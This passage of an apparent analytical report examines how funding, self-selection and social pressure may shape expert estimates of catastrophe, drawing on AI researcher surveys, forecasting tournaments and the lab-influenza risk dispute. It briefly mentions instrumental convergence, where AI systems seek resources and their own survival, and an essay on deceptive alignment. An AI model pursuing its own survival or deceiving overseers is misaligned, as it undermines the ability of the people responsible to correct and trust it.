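In one well-documented case, industry experts were more pessimistic than other experts. *The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations* (Anadon, Nemet and Verdolini, 2013) combined three elicitations in which 67 American and European experts forecast what nuclear reactors would cost to build in 2030. Each expert was asked for a central estimate and a range, and most gave separate estimates for different levels of public research spending. Like estimates of catastrophic risk, these forecasts were judgments about an uncertain future, though they concerned cost rather than danger.

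After adjusting for the type of reactor, the research budget and whether the expert worked in the United States or Europe, Anadon's team found that industry experts expected costs 32% higher than academics did. Experts in public institutions expected costs 14% higher. (The team read these percentages directly from a model of the logarithm of cost. An exact conversion gives about 37% and 15%.)

A company that builds reactors would normally want governments and investors to think that reactors will be cheap. If that interest had shaped its experts' forecasts, they should have been lower than the academics'. Anadon's team suggest that industry experts think more about labour, materials, licences and permits, which academics can more easily overlook. American experts expected costs about 22% lower than Europeans did, which fits this explanation because Europe had more recent experience of building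 reactors and going over budget.

Knowledge is the more natural explanation here, but financial motives, which nobody measured, could also have played a part. A company that wants subsidies may benefit from a forecast of high costs, because a cheap reactor wouldn't need public help. A professor who hopes for grants to develop a new kind of reactor has a reason to believe it will be affordable.

Actual costs in 2030 should show which group forecast better, but not why. Well-informed people can also have a motive to slant their forecasts, and a biased forecast can be right by luck.

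The psychologists in Murrie's experiment all read the same files, so neither side had better information. But toxicologists and nuclear engineers learn things at work that outsiders don't know, as do AI company staff, who can see models before the public does. If AI company staff and academics gave different estimates of catastrophic risk, we couldn't tell from that alone whether working for the companies had biased the staff or given them better information.

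### How far this carries to p(doom)

An expert in a court case knows which answer the lawyer's client wants. A foundation that worries about AI has a much vaguer preference, so it should influence its grantees' estimates less strongly, or at least less precisely, than a client does in court. AI researchers have also often thought about the risk for years before anyone pays them, whereas the psychologists had no opinion about the offenders until they opened the files.

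Other differences suggest a larger effect. No manual tells anyone how to score the chance of an AI catastrophe, and Murrie's team expected allegiance to be stronger where judgments have less structure. The difference between their two instruments supports this. But McAuliff and Arter found no significant effect on overall ratings, and Otzipka and Volbert found at most a modest one, which is a reason for caution.

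Murrie's team also argued that their experiment was a weak test, because the experts spent only 15 minutes with the lawyer. A researcher who depends on grants may spend ten years among colleagues who share the funder's concerns, and needs the next grant to keep the job. That could shift someone's beliefs much further than a day's pay does, or no further if most of the effect comes from knowing which side one is on. None of these experiments followed people for long enough to find out.

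The figure of 0.85 can't be applied to AI either, and there is no defensible way to convert it into percentage points of p(doom). It measures the gap between two opposing sides relative to how much experts varied when scoring sex offenders. The gap between either side and a neutral expert may well be smaller.

Court experts also change clients, so researchers can compare one person's judgments for different sides. Of the 206 psychologists in Neal's survey, 140 would accept death-penalty work from the defence, the prosecution or the court. AI researchers seldom move between opposing groups, such as an AI safety charity and a campaign against AI regulation, and those who join either have usually chosen it partly because of what they already believe about the risk.

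## How funding can shift a field's estimates by selection

A funder can raise or lower a field's typical risk estimate without anyone exaggerating or changing their mind, because funding helps determine who can afford to work in the field. Nobody seems to have measured how much this happens in research on AI or pandemic risk. The best evidence that this effect could matter comes from arithmetic and computer simulations.

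### Who enters the field

Suppose 1,000 researchers could work on some catastrophic risk, and their median estimate of its probability is 2%. Their estimates follow a bell curve on the log-odds scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, so about two thirds fall between 0.5% and 8%. A foundation then starts funding research on the risk, and only researchers whose estimates exceed 5% enter the field.

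On the log-odds scale, 5% is 0.63 standard deviations above the median. About 26% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so 264 people qualify. Half of them, or 132 of the original 1,000, give estimates above 9.8%, which is 1.12 standard deviations above the original median. A survey of the funded field would find a median estimate of about 10%, five times the median for everyone who could have worked on the risk. Surveying more people in the field would make the 10% figure more precise but would not correct for the selection.

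The foundation could also back some sceptics, meaning people who put the risk at 5% or less.

| Sceptics in the field, alongside the 264 | Sceptics' share of the field | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 9.8% |
| 88 | 25% | 7.6% |
| 264 | 50% | 5% |
| All 736 | 74% | 2% |

Although the split is even, the median is still two and a half times the original. As long as sceptics make up less than half of the field, how sceptical they are doesn't affect the median, so an estimate of one in a million has the same effect as an estimate of 4%.

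A strict cut-off at 5% is unrealistic, but a gradual preference has a similar effect. Suppose that a person who puts the odds of catastrophe four times higher than another person does is twice as likely to join the field. The field's median estimate is then 5.9%. In general, if the chance of joining is proportional to the odds raised to the power *k*, the median log-odds rise by *k* times the square of the standard deviation. Here *k* is 0.5, so the rise is 0.5 × 1.5², or 1.125.

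The effect of selection depends heavily on how much people disagree to begin with, because the standard deviation is squared. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the same preference would raise the median only from 2% to 2.3%. Plentiful data usually narrow disagreement, so this is one way the funding effect could grow as data become scarcer, even if money doesn't influence anyone's judgment.

The numbers in this example are invented, and the original 2% is not necessarily right. The 264 people who entered the field may have been the ones who understood the risk.

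### Funding a method

Selection can also continue after people enter a field. In 2017 the philosophers Holman and Bruner described "industrial selection", in which a company backs researchers whose methods already suit it. Their example was research on drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Some researchers thought that suppressing them would prevent heart attacks, and others doubted it. Companies funded studies that measured heartbeats, in which the drugs looked very successful. Later studies that counted deaths showed that the drugs were killing patients.

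Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, explain how Holman and Bruner simulated this process.

1. Each of 20 researchers chooses between two treatments, tests the one that seems better, and updates their beliefs using their own results and those of colleagues.
2. Researchers use different methods, so the same treatment does better in some researchers' tests than in others'. The simulation draws each researcher's methodological bias at random from a bell curve.
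3. The company funds researchers whose bias in favour of its product exceeds a set threshold.
4. The money makes these researchers more productive, so their results become a larger share of the evidence that everyone sees.
5. Some researchers leave, and newcomers replace them.

The last two steps can reinforce each other. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) points out that well-funded scientists can train more students, who then tend to produce similar results.

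In one set of simulations, the better treatment worked 50% of the time and the other 45%. Even modest company funding quickly drew researchers away from the better treatment. The effect was stronger when methods varied more, because the company could then choose researchers with more extreme methods. Many philosophers of science have recommended using a variety of methods to protect against bias, but this result shows that a funder can exploit that variety.

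An independent funder that rewarded productivity made matters worse, because the company's money had already made the researchers it favoured more productive. Ignoring company-funded work when judging applicants did help, but a real funder often can't tell which work a company funded. Company ties in social media research were also concentrated among prolific authors, though it isn't known whether the ties helped make them prolific.

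Holman and Bruner assumed the company knows each researcher's bias in advance. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto thought this unrealistic and suspected it explained the result, so they built a version in which the company has to learn. The company starts with no information about 100 researchers. Over 400 rounds, it becomes more likely to fund someone again after a result it likes and less likely after one it dislikes. To their surprise, the company could still prevent agreement on the truth, and when methods varied enough, it could lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. A second funder that chose researchers at random weakened the company's influence, so methods had to vary more before the company could prevail.

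Their version still makes the company stronger than a real one. The company can fund as many researchers as it likes, and researchers learn only from funded studies. In reality, an economist who doubts that AI is dangerous can publish on a university salary. In their version, researchers also never change their methods, so nobody can persuade a colleague to abandon a flawed one.

More importantly, both versions assume that the company wants the wrong answer. A funder that wanted the right answer could use the same process to bring researchers to the truth faster. The simulations therefore show that selection can move a field, but not whether a real field has moved away from the truth.

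In AI risk, funding can select for a way of reasoning, much as it can select for a method in other fields. One researcher might start from scenarios about superintelligent machines and another from the history of earlier technologies. A foundation that mostly supported the first kind of researcher would get more papers, more students and probably higher estimates, all from people who already reasoned this way before they applied. Researchers eventually found the flaw in the heartbeat studies by counting deaths, but there are no AI catastrophes to count, so a mistaken way of reasoning could last much longer.

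### Sharing only some results

An interested party can influence outsiders without funding any research if it can choose which results they hear about. In 1954 the tobacco industry sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised the research most favourable to smoking. Weatherall and colleagues call this tactic selective sharing, and simulated it to find out how well it could work without fraud.

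In their simulation, scientists compare an old treatment that works half the time with a new one that works slightly more often. Policymakers initially doubt the new treatment. They hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on only those real results in which the new treatment did badly.

If the new treatment works 55% of the time and each study has ten patients, about 26% of studies will find by chance that it works less than half the time. With 20 scientists testing it, the propagandist has about five such studies to share each round. Under many conditions, the scientists became more than 99% confident in the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite.

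Larger studies protect the policymakers best. With 1,000 patients in each study, fewer than one study in 1,000 would give a misleading result, and the propagandist would have almost nothing to share. It also helps if the new treatment is much better than the old one, or if each policymaker hears from more of the scientists. Adding scientists without increasing the number each policymaker hears from often leaves the policymakers worse off, because it gives the propagandist more misleading results to share.

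Policymakers in the simulation could count a study twice if they heard about it from both a scientist and the propagandist. Removing this double counting weakened the propagandist but did not change the overall pattern. The assumption that policymakers never discount results because of the propagandist's motives is more questionable. Real officials who recognise a lobbyist should be harder to fool, although Weatherall and colleagues note that propagandists often are, or pose as, qualified scientists.

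They also replaced the propagandist with a journalist who always reported one result on each side. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly than if the journalist had reported everything. Schöppl (2025), in *Industry influencing collective scientific reasoning*, used a less simplified simulation in which companies either hid unwelcome private research or steered scientists towards uninformative experiments. Industry influence remained a plausible threat even under very optimistic assumptions.

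Experts' estimates of catastrophic risk vary widely, as the results of small studies do, so a campaign group or an AI company can find a sincere estimate that suits it. Hearing from more experts would help the public only if neither side had chosen them.

### The 2008 Oxford survey

One of the best-known estimates from a self-selected group comes from a conference in Oxford in July 2008. The host was the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University centre that studied threats to humanity's survival. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports participants' best guesses about disasters before 2100. The median estimate for human extinction from any cause was 19%. The medians for individual causes included 5% for superintelligent AI, 5% for weapons based on molecular nanotechnology, 2% for the worst engineered pandemic and 0.05% for the worst natural one.

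Someone who thinks extinction is a remote possibility has little reason to spend four days at such a conference, so the participants were probably more worried than other scholars. But they had not all come because of AI. According to Oxford Martin School's *Conference* (2008), the topics included nuclear terrorism, comets, supernovas and ecological disasters. Selection may therefore have raised the 19% total more than the 5% for AI, though there is no survey of similar experts who stayed away for comparison.

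A second kind of selection occurred within the questionnaire. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, though they acknowledge that some may have meant zero. Suppose a fifth of the participants left a question blank because they thought the risk was nil. The correct median would then be the 37.5th percentile of the recorded answers rather than the 50th.

The survey shows how a number from a particular group can come to be used as a general estimate of the risk to humanity, even though the survey's report says to take the results "with a grain of salt". It doesn't show that money raised anyone's estimate, because the report doesn't say who paid the participants.

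Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 66 sources that estimated catastrophic risks and found that 45% relied at least partly on subjective opinion, including every source on AI. Averaging many opinions can cancel out individual errors, but only if people judge independently. Beard and colleagues warn that conference participants may influence one another, and that even an anonymous online survey may not solve this in a close-knit field.

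Selection would remain a problem even if everyone judged independently. If the 264 people in the worked example had formed their views without ever meeting, their median would still be about 10%.

### Accounts from inside the field

Some people inside the field have raised the same concern. *In group “consensus” could just be selection effects*, a comment on a forum for effective altruists, suggests that the community may choose its researchers because "they published other qualitative arguments that we agree with". The commenter thinks selection is especially dangerous in this field because the case for worrying depends heavily on qualitative argument. If people join because they accept an argument, their later agreement with it adds little evidence that it is correct.

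People may be drawn to the field by something other than money. *three biases that made me believe in ai risk*, a forum essay, is by someone whose skills in mathematics and computer science already offered wealth, fun and respect. The writer still wanted "cosmic significance", which work on existential risk promised. This is one person's account of their own motives, written after they had become a sceptic, so it doesn't show how common the experience is. But it suggests that a foundation's grants may attract people who were looking for meaning and would have accepted less money.

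Selection also affects which arguments get developed. People who find the case for AI catastrophe unconvincing usually work on something else, and few spend years writing a detailed rebuttal. A newcomer will then find the worried side better prepared, even if its case is no stronger. Defenders of the field can reply that people have argued about AI risk for decades, so the main objections are easy to find and anyone can weigh them. That is a good answer for readers with time to study the question, but many people rely on what the experts seem to think.

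Insiders also describe social pressure, which differs from selection because it acts on people already in the field. This pressure can push estimates up or down. One forecaster felt pressure to accept a popular argument that careful step-by-step estimates come out too low. Another researcher felt tempted to give a lower figure than they believed, to avoid making the field look strange.

### Selection without bias

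Selection by belief is normal in science. People who think malaria matters are more likely to study it, and their concern isn't usually treated as a reason to doubt that malaria kills people. If AI risk researchers were worried before they took their jobs, as Alexander's evidence about early belief suggests, they may have chosen their work sensibly.

The comparison with malaria research holds only in part. Malaria researchers can count deaths, so even an unusually worried group of them would arrive at roughly the right number. AI risk researchers have no such count to work from, so their published estimates can directly reflect the beliefs that led them to join the field.

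A better defence is that learning about a risk may raise people's estimates of it. An engineer who has never thought about AI catastrophe might say 1%, then 10% after studying the arguments for a year. If so, the gap between insiders and outsiders reflects knowledge, and giving outsiders equal weight would make the combined estimate less accurate.

People who learn about a risk and become less worried may leave the field. Suppose 100 people start out estimating a risk at 5%. After a year's study, half have raised their estimate to 8% and half have lowered it to 2%, so the average is still 5%. If those at 2% lose interest and take other jobs, everyone who remains gives an estimate of 8% and can truthfully say that studying the risk made them more worried. To find out how studying the risk changes people's estimates, researchers would have to follow those who left as well as those who stayed.

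### Why selection and pressure need different corrections

Selection and pressure can produce the same median estimate. In the worked example, the funded field has a median of about 10% because people with lower estimates never joined. Suppose instead that researchers join regardless of their beliefs, with a median of 2%, and that pressure from funders or colleagues then multiplies everyone's stated odds by 5.3. The median would again be about 10%.

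In the second field, pressure has raised each person's estimate, and dividing the odds by 5.3 would recover what they would have said without it. In the first field, people report their own unaltered judgment, so the same division would misrepresent them. Correcting that field's sample requires adding the estimates of people who could have joined but didn't.

Anonymous replies can reveal pressure on what people say, but not pressure that has changed what they believe, and they don't correct for selection. Interviewing outsiders would reveal the same gap, between 2% and 10%, in either field, so the gap alone can't show which correction to use. Applying both corrections to a field affected only by selection would lower the median to 2% and then to 0.4%.

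## What estimates of AI and pandemic catastrophe show

In 2023 the typical AI researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe at about 5%. The median was at least that high among researchers in companies, researchers in universities, and people who had hardly thought about the subject. This is good evidence that neither salaries nor grants produced the typical estimate. It is much weaker evidence about specialists in AI risk, because the people who know the arguments best are often those who found them persuasive and now earn a living from them. In pandemic research, two sides with opposite stakes in the same experiments gave estimates that differed more than a millionfold.

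### What AI researchers answer

The newest large survey is the 2024 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts published in September 2026. It covers 1,580 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The title of *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The group calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but its 2023 round had 2,778 respondents.

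AI Impacts has asked AI researchers nearly the same questions since 2016, and it examined the respondents to its 2023 survey in unusual detail. For that survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) invited everyone they could reach who had published at any of six leading venues in 2022. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. They offered everyone $50 because a pilot had shown that this raised the response rate, and 15% took part.

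Each respondent got one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. Nearly everyone also got a broader question, in which they had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divide 100% probability among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad.

| What the 2023 question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
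| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same, because humans cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "Extremely bad" outcomes, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

The third question describes only one way the catastrophe in the first could happen, so its answers should have been lower. They were higher, probably because naming a cause made the danger easier to imagine. The common summary that more than half of respondents gave at least 10% is true only for the question that mentioned loss of control, not for the other three.

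The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of answers were very high. The middle 90% of answers to the first question ran from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

### Company researchers, academics and the uninterested

The survey allows a rough comparison of company researchers with academics, which helps distinguish the three views of AI money. If companies led their researchers to exaggerate the danger or play it down, the two groups' answers should differ. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by the organization's leader, Katja Grace, reports that both groups had medians of at least 5% in 2023, so company researchers did not, as a group, dismiss the danger.

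But medians of 5% and 10% would both count as "at least 5%", so either group's median could be twice the other's. The industry group also includes people whose employers have no stake in the argument over extinction. And because respondents knew the results would be anonymous, their answers don't show what they would say in public with their employer's name attached.

The two groups do seem to differ on a related question, whether AI will set off explosive growth in its own abilities. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical that such growth would happen. That could reflect the companies' interest in impressive forecasts, or what their staff had seen of unreleased systems. Even so, 20 of the 25 named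 the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so concern was not limited to company employees.

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than people. The most useful group is those who answered "very little" or "a little", because they had the least interest in the subject and had at most talked about it a few times. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample.

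Ordinary AI researchers are unlikely to hold a grant for work on AI risk, to have chosen their career because of it, or to have answered a survey out of concern about it. A funding effect on specialists therefore can't explain why their median estimate is 5%. The timing also doesn't support the idea that donors influenced them indirectly by paying for publicity about extinction. The median for extremely bad outcomes was already 5% in 2016, before most of the spending that Weiss-Blatt describes. Between 2022 and 2023, when two well-publicised open letters warned about AI, the share of researchers who gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

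The median can stay the same while some estimates change, since 5% is a natural round number for "unlikely but possible". Researchers' views on policy may also have changed since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic, and 38% said faster progress would. The two questions differ too much to measure a trend, and AI has advanced so much in three years that researchers would not need encouragement from a sponsor to become more cautious.

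Uninterested researchers agree with everyone else, which is some evidence that money isn't biasing the estimates but not that the estimates are accurate, because these respondents have the least reason to trust their own numbers. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and others in which college graduates estimated the risk from AI in two formats. Those who first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X" gave estimates nearly a million times lower. Grace replies that someone who really believes the risk is 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. She also points out that people who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher figures, although they have had time to compare AI with other remote dangers. Both replies are sensible, but such a large effect in a similar task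 still suggests that a 5% answer can depend on the form of the question.

### Who replied

Because 85% of the researchers contacted did not take part, worried researchers could be overrepresented. If researchers with estimates above the true median were 1.5 times as likely to reply as those below it, the true median would be at the 40th percentile of the published answers instead of the 50th. If they were three times as likely, it would be at the 25th percentile. For the question with 1,321 answers, the 25th percentile is between 0% and 5%.

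A commenter on the forum post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* argues that a threefold or even twofold difference in response rates between concerned and unconcerned researchers would be surprising. The largest differences between known groups, such as academics and company staff or junior and senior authors, were about 1.5-fold, and opinions about AI risk should affect response rates less directly than these group differences do. The commenter estimates that if 40% of respondents are concerned, the true share might be 30% or 50%. Another commenter suspected that unconcerned researchers never opened the survey.

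AI Impacts has some evidence on how selection affected its survey. About 15% of the people who looked at questions left without answering any, but human extinction did not come up until the third page, and 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Known differences between groups also partly offset each other. Women replied less often than men and expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also replied less often, but gave higher medians for extinction or disempowerment. Selection may well have raised the survey's figures somewhat, but it probably did not turn a negligible estimate into 5%.

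Stronger selection produces very different numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to an audience at Harvard University before an event, and the mean answer was 50.5%, with the median in the 40% to 60% band. The organisers had changed the wording slightly and offered ranges instead of a blank to fill in, and AI had advanced in the more than two years since the researchers' survey. Even so, much of the gap probably arose because people who attend an evening about existential risk are unusually worried about it, and a free event can select for worry about as strongly as a foundation's grants can.

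### The survey's own funders

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts got some of its money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, both of which treat AI as a possible threat to humanity's existence. Some researchers suspected that the effective altruism movement had influenced the questions in AI Impacts' survey. Weiss-Blatt told the magazine that more and more people were "reconsidering letting effective altruism set the agenda" for the AI industry and its regulation.

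Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey's questions and declined to take part. He said many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and objected that some asked respondents to assume that machines outperform humans at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam did take part and regretted it, because the survey did not specify how extinction would happen.

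These complaints can be checked against the survey results. The question about extremely bad outcomes made the assumption Dietterich disliked, but it produced the lowest mean in the survey. The three extinction questions did not make that assumption. Van Erven objected to the lack of a mechanism, but the only extinction question that named one got higher answers, so leaving it out did not obviously inflate the others. Dietterich's broader objection is harder to dismiss. Asking for a probability of extinction implies that the question deserves an answer, and a research group with other sponsors might have used the survey time to ask about discrimination or privacy.

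Grace answers the charge about funders in the FAQ. She says that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little incentive to please anyone. She adds that much of the money raised for the survey went to respondents, and that it would be "weird to pay $100k to reduce non-response bias" and then feel obliged to reintroduce that bias.

The argument about payments is the better of the two. Payment attracts people who don't care about the topic, and a group that wanted alarming answers would do well to rely on volunteers instead. But the argument is only about who replies, and the critics objected mainly to the questions. The argument that money is easy to find is weak. A drug company's favourite investigator could make it too, and the money may be easy to find because donors like this kind of result.

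The paper's acknowledgements also hint at how close the survey is to its field's donors. They thank many people for help with the research, including Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy and the AI-safety donor Jaan Tallinn, but don't say whether each person only commented on a draft, which would be harmless, or had a say in the questions, which would matter more. Grace told Scientific American that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think, and that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct.

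The survey has protections that many industry-funded drug trials lacked. Its authors registered their analysis in advance, tested the questions on researchers, and reported all the wordings, including those that gave lower figures. Anyone who distrusts the sponsors can quote the 9% mean instead of the 19.4% one. These protections would not remove any influence a sponsor had over which subjects the survey covered.

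### Why knowledge and interest are hard to separate

Severin Field's *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about their familiarity with the main ideas of AI safety and their reactions to its arguments, and found that the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with those ideas. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. Yet 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so most of them held that view without knowing a central argument for it.

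Defenders of high estimates can argue that sceptics haven't read enough about the subject, but a critic can reply that only believers read about it, since an engineer who thinks it fanciful has no reason to learn its vocabulary. Field surveyed each person once, so the survey can't show whether familiarity or concern came first. Jobs in AI safety would also produce a link between the two, because employers pay people to do the reading and usually hire those who already care.

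In the 2023 survey, people who had hardly thought about the subject still gave a median of 5%, which suggests a weaker link than Field's result does. The two findings are compatible because Field measured how concerned people were, and two people who both say 5% can disagree about whether that is alarming.

Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (2026) compares people with a strong financial interest in AI to people with almost none. The company polled its own staff and US adults in August 2026. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but 91% of the staff who responded expected it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public.

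The groups disagreed mainly about the future, which suggests that they extrapolate differently. If the staff simply knew existing products better, the groups should have disagreed about the present as well. Employees may expect more progress because they have watched several generations of models improve from the inside, because they own shares that depend on that improvement, or because only people who expected it took the job. The question concerned scientific ability, not catastrophe, so the gap is not direct evidence about p(doom). But someone who expects much more capable AI by 2030 also has more reason to fear it by then, so an interest in optimistic forecasts of ability could raise estimates of danger.

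The leaders of the AI-safety and existential-risk field are the hardest group to interpret. They know the arguments as well as anybody, but many depend on philanthropic money, and few would have entered the field if they had thought the risk was tiny. In February 2026, 59 of them gave a median estimate of 25% for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. That is five times the median of AI researchers in 2023, though it covers all causes, not only AI. In the selection model, a gap of that size can arise without anyone changing their mind.

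AI companies' products now produce estimates too. Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the first of the extinction questions. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. These outputs aren't independent opinions. In 18% of cases the model's explanation referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, so chatbots may be repeating the AI Impacts figures to readers. Developers also control the training, and could presumably make the models output 0.1% or 50%.

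Among Kauk's models, the typical estimate was 7.0% for the cheapest to use and 13.2% for the most expensive. This difference fits the view that companies sell AI by making it sound dangerous, but more expensive models are also usually more capable and may just reproduce the human debate more fully. Models from Chinese developers gave slightly higher estimates than American ones, which doesn't suggest that the 10% comes from the donors Weiss-Blatt describes, who mostly fund work in the United States and Britain.

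### Which way the foundation leaned

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has been the largest funder of work on AI risk. It has funded some very low estimates as well as the high ones its critics would expect. It helped to fund the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite. The participants included specialists in particular risks and superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records in predicting elections, wars and other events that happen within a year or two.

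| Median estimate for 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists in that risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | 2.13% | 12% |
| An engineered pathogen causes human extinction | 0.01% | 1% |

The superforecasters' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was an eighth of the specialists' estimate, and for engineered pathogens it was a hundredth. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism event, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The specialists knew more, but they were also much closer to effective altruism, the movement whose donors paid for the tournament.

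In a later project from the same institute, people who were worried about AI spent weeks discussing their differences with people who were not. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Open Philanthropy had asked for this comparison, although it was awkward for the organisation.

In 2023 the foundation also offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its views on when AI would become as capable as people and how likely that was to end in catastrophe. Six essays won. One argued from financial market data that investors did not expect transformative AI within 30 years, and another was called *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*. A tobacco company in the 1950s would not have paid for essays challenging its position. But the prize money was less than 1% of the $36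 million that Redwood Research received in a single grant, and a salary can support a believer for a decade, far longer than the months a prize supports a sceptic. The contest is therefore good evidence that the foundation tolerated disagreement, but weak evidence about which researchers its money kept in the field.

In December 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky accused the foundation of favouring estimates that were too moderate, the opposite of Weiss-Blatt's accusation. Yudkowsky thinks catastrophe is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligent AI with present methods, so in his view a researcher who gives an estimate of 10% is reassuring the public.

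The two accusations conflict less than they seem to, because each critic measures bias from a different starting point. The odds at 10% are about 11 times the odds at 1%, and the odds at 95% are about 170 times the odds at 10%. A foundation whose grantees mostly said 10% would look alarmist to someone at 1% and complacent to someone at 95%. Both critics could even be right, if the foundation funded people in the middle and left out those at either end. Funding would then make a field's estimates more uniform without necessarily making them higher. Donors who want to influence governments have a reason to prefer this, since officials are more likely to listen to someone who says 10% than someone who says 95%.

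Yudkowsky also has an interest in the question. He founded an institute that depends on donations and argues that the danger is far greater than 10%, so when more money goes to moderate researchers, less goes to people who share his view. This doesn't make him wrong, but it means that neither accuser is a neutral judge of which estimates are moderate.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts called LEAP, and an early mistake shows how easily a forecast's meaning can change when it is reported. *Introducing LEAP* carries a correction to a result about how fast AI would advance by 2030. The experts had estimated what share of the panel would later say that a "rapid" scenario best matched events, and their average answer was 23%. The institute had reported this as the probability of that scenario. An average of 23% could reflect a 23% chance of rapid progress,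 but it could also reflect an expectation that the panel would be split in hindsight. The institute fixed the mistake after a critic on a public forum found it, and most quoted p(doom) figures don't get that much checking.

### The chance of a pandemic from a laboratory

In the dispute about laboratory-made influenza, unlike the AI debate, experts on both sides showed their calculations. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam altered a strain of bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. Supporters said such work would help identify dangerous strains in nature. Critics feared that an infected laboratory worker could start a pandemic. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for such experiments.

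That year the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby published an estimate of the danger in the journal *mBio*. They used American records for high-containment laboratories, which showed four accidental infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year for each laboratory. They multiplied this rate by the chance that one infected worker would set off widespread transmission, estimated at 5% to 60% in published models. The result was a risk of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory per year.

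Fouchier replied in the same journal in 2015, arguing that records covering many kinds of laboratory and microbe are a poor guide to the risk at a facility built for this purpose. His staff kept infected ferrets in sealed cabinets, wore respirators and had flu vaccinations, and they could be treated and isolated after an accident. After allowing for each precaution in turn, he concluded that an infection should spread beyond the laboratory less than once in 33 billion years.

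| | Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) | Fouchier (2015) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Infections recorded across US high-containment laboratories | The precautions in his own facility |
| Treatment of precautions | Already reflected in the accident records | Multiplied together as further reductions |
| Yearly risk for one laboratory | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 33 billion |

The estimates differ by a factor of at least 3 million, and by about 33 million at the top of the Lipsitch and Inglesby range. Most of this difference must come from the allowances for safety measures, because switching from the highest to the lowest published figure for onward spread changes the result only 12-fold.

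Multiplying such allowances is valid only if the precautions fail independently. Suppose a laboratory has three safeguards, each of which fails once in 100 times. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million times. But if one in ten failures of the first has a cause that also makes the other two fail, such as a badly trained worker, all three fail together about once in 1,000 times, which is a thousand times as often. A good safety record cannot support a number like Fouchier's either, because ten years without an infection are statistically compatible with a risk of about one in four each year.

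His objection to the records had some merit, though, because none of the four infections involved influenza, and a laboratory with better equipment than average should be safer than average. Those differences could easily justify an estimate ten or even a hundred times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's, but an estimate millions of times lower requires confidence that nothing has been overlooked. In 2014, even the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had every reason to be careful, exposed its own staff to anthrax and sent out a flu sample contaminated with a dangerous strain.

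Both sides had a stake in the estimates. The funding pause stopped the kind of experiment that had made Fouchier famous, and a high estimate could have ended that work for good. Lipsitch had helped found a group of scientists that campaigned to restrict such experiments, so he had a public position to defend. Inglesby directed a biosecurity centre, and such centres attract more support when people fear pandemics. Open Philanthropy became a major funder of that centre, but its large grants came after the 2014 estimate and can't have caused it.

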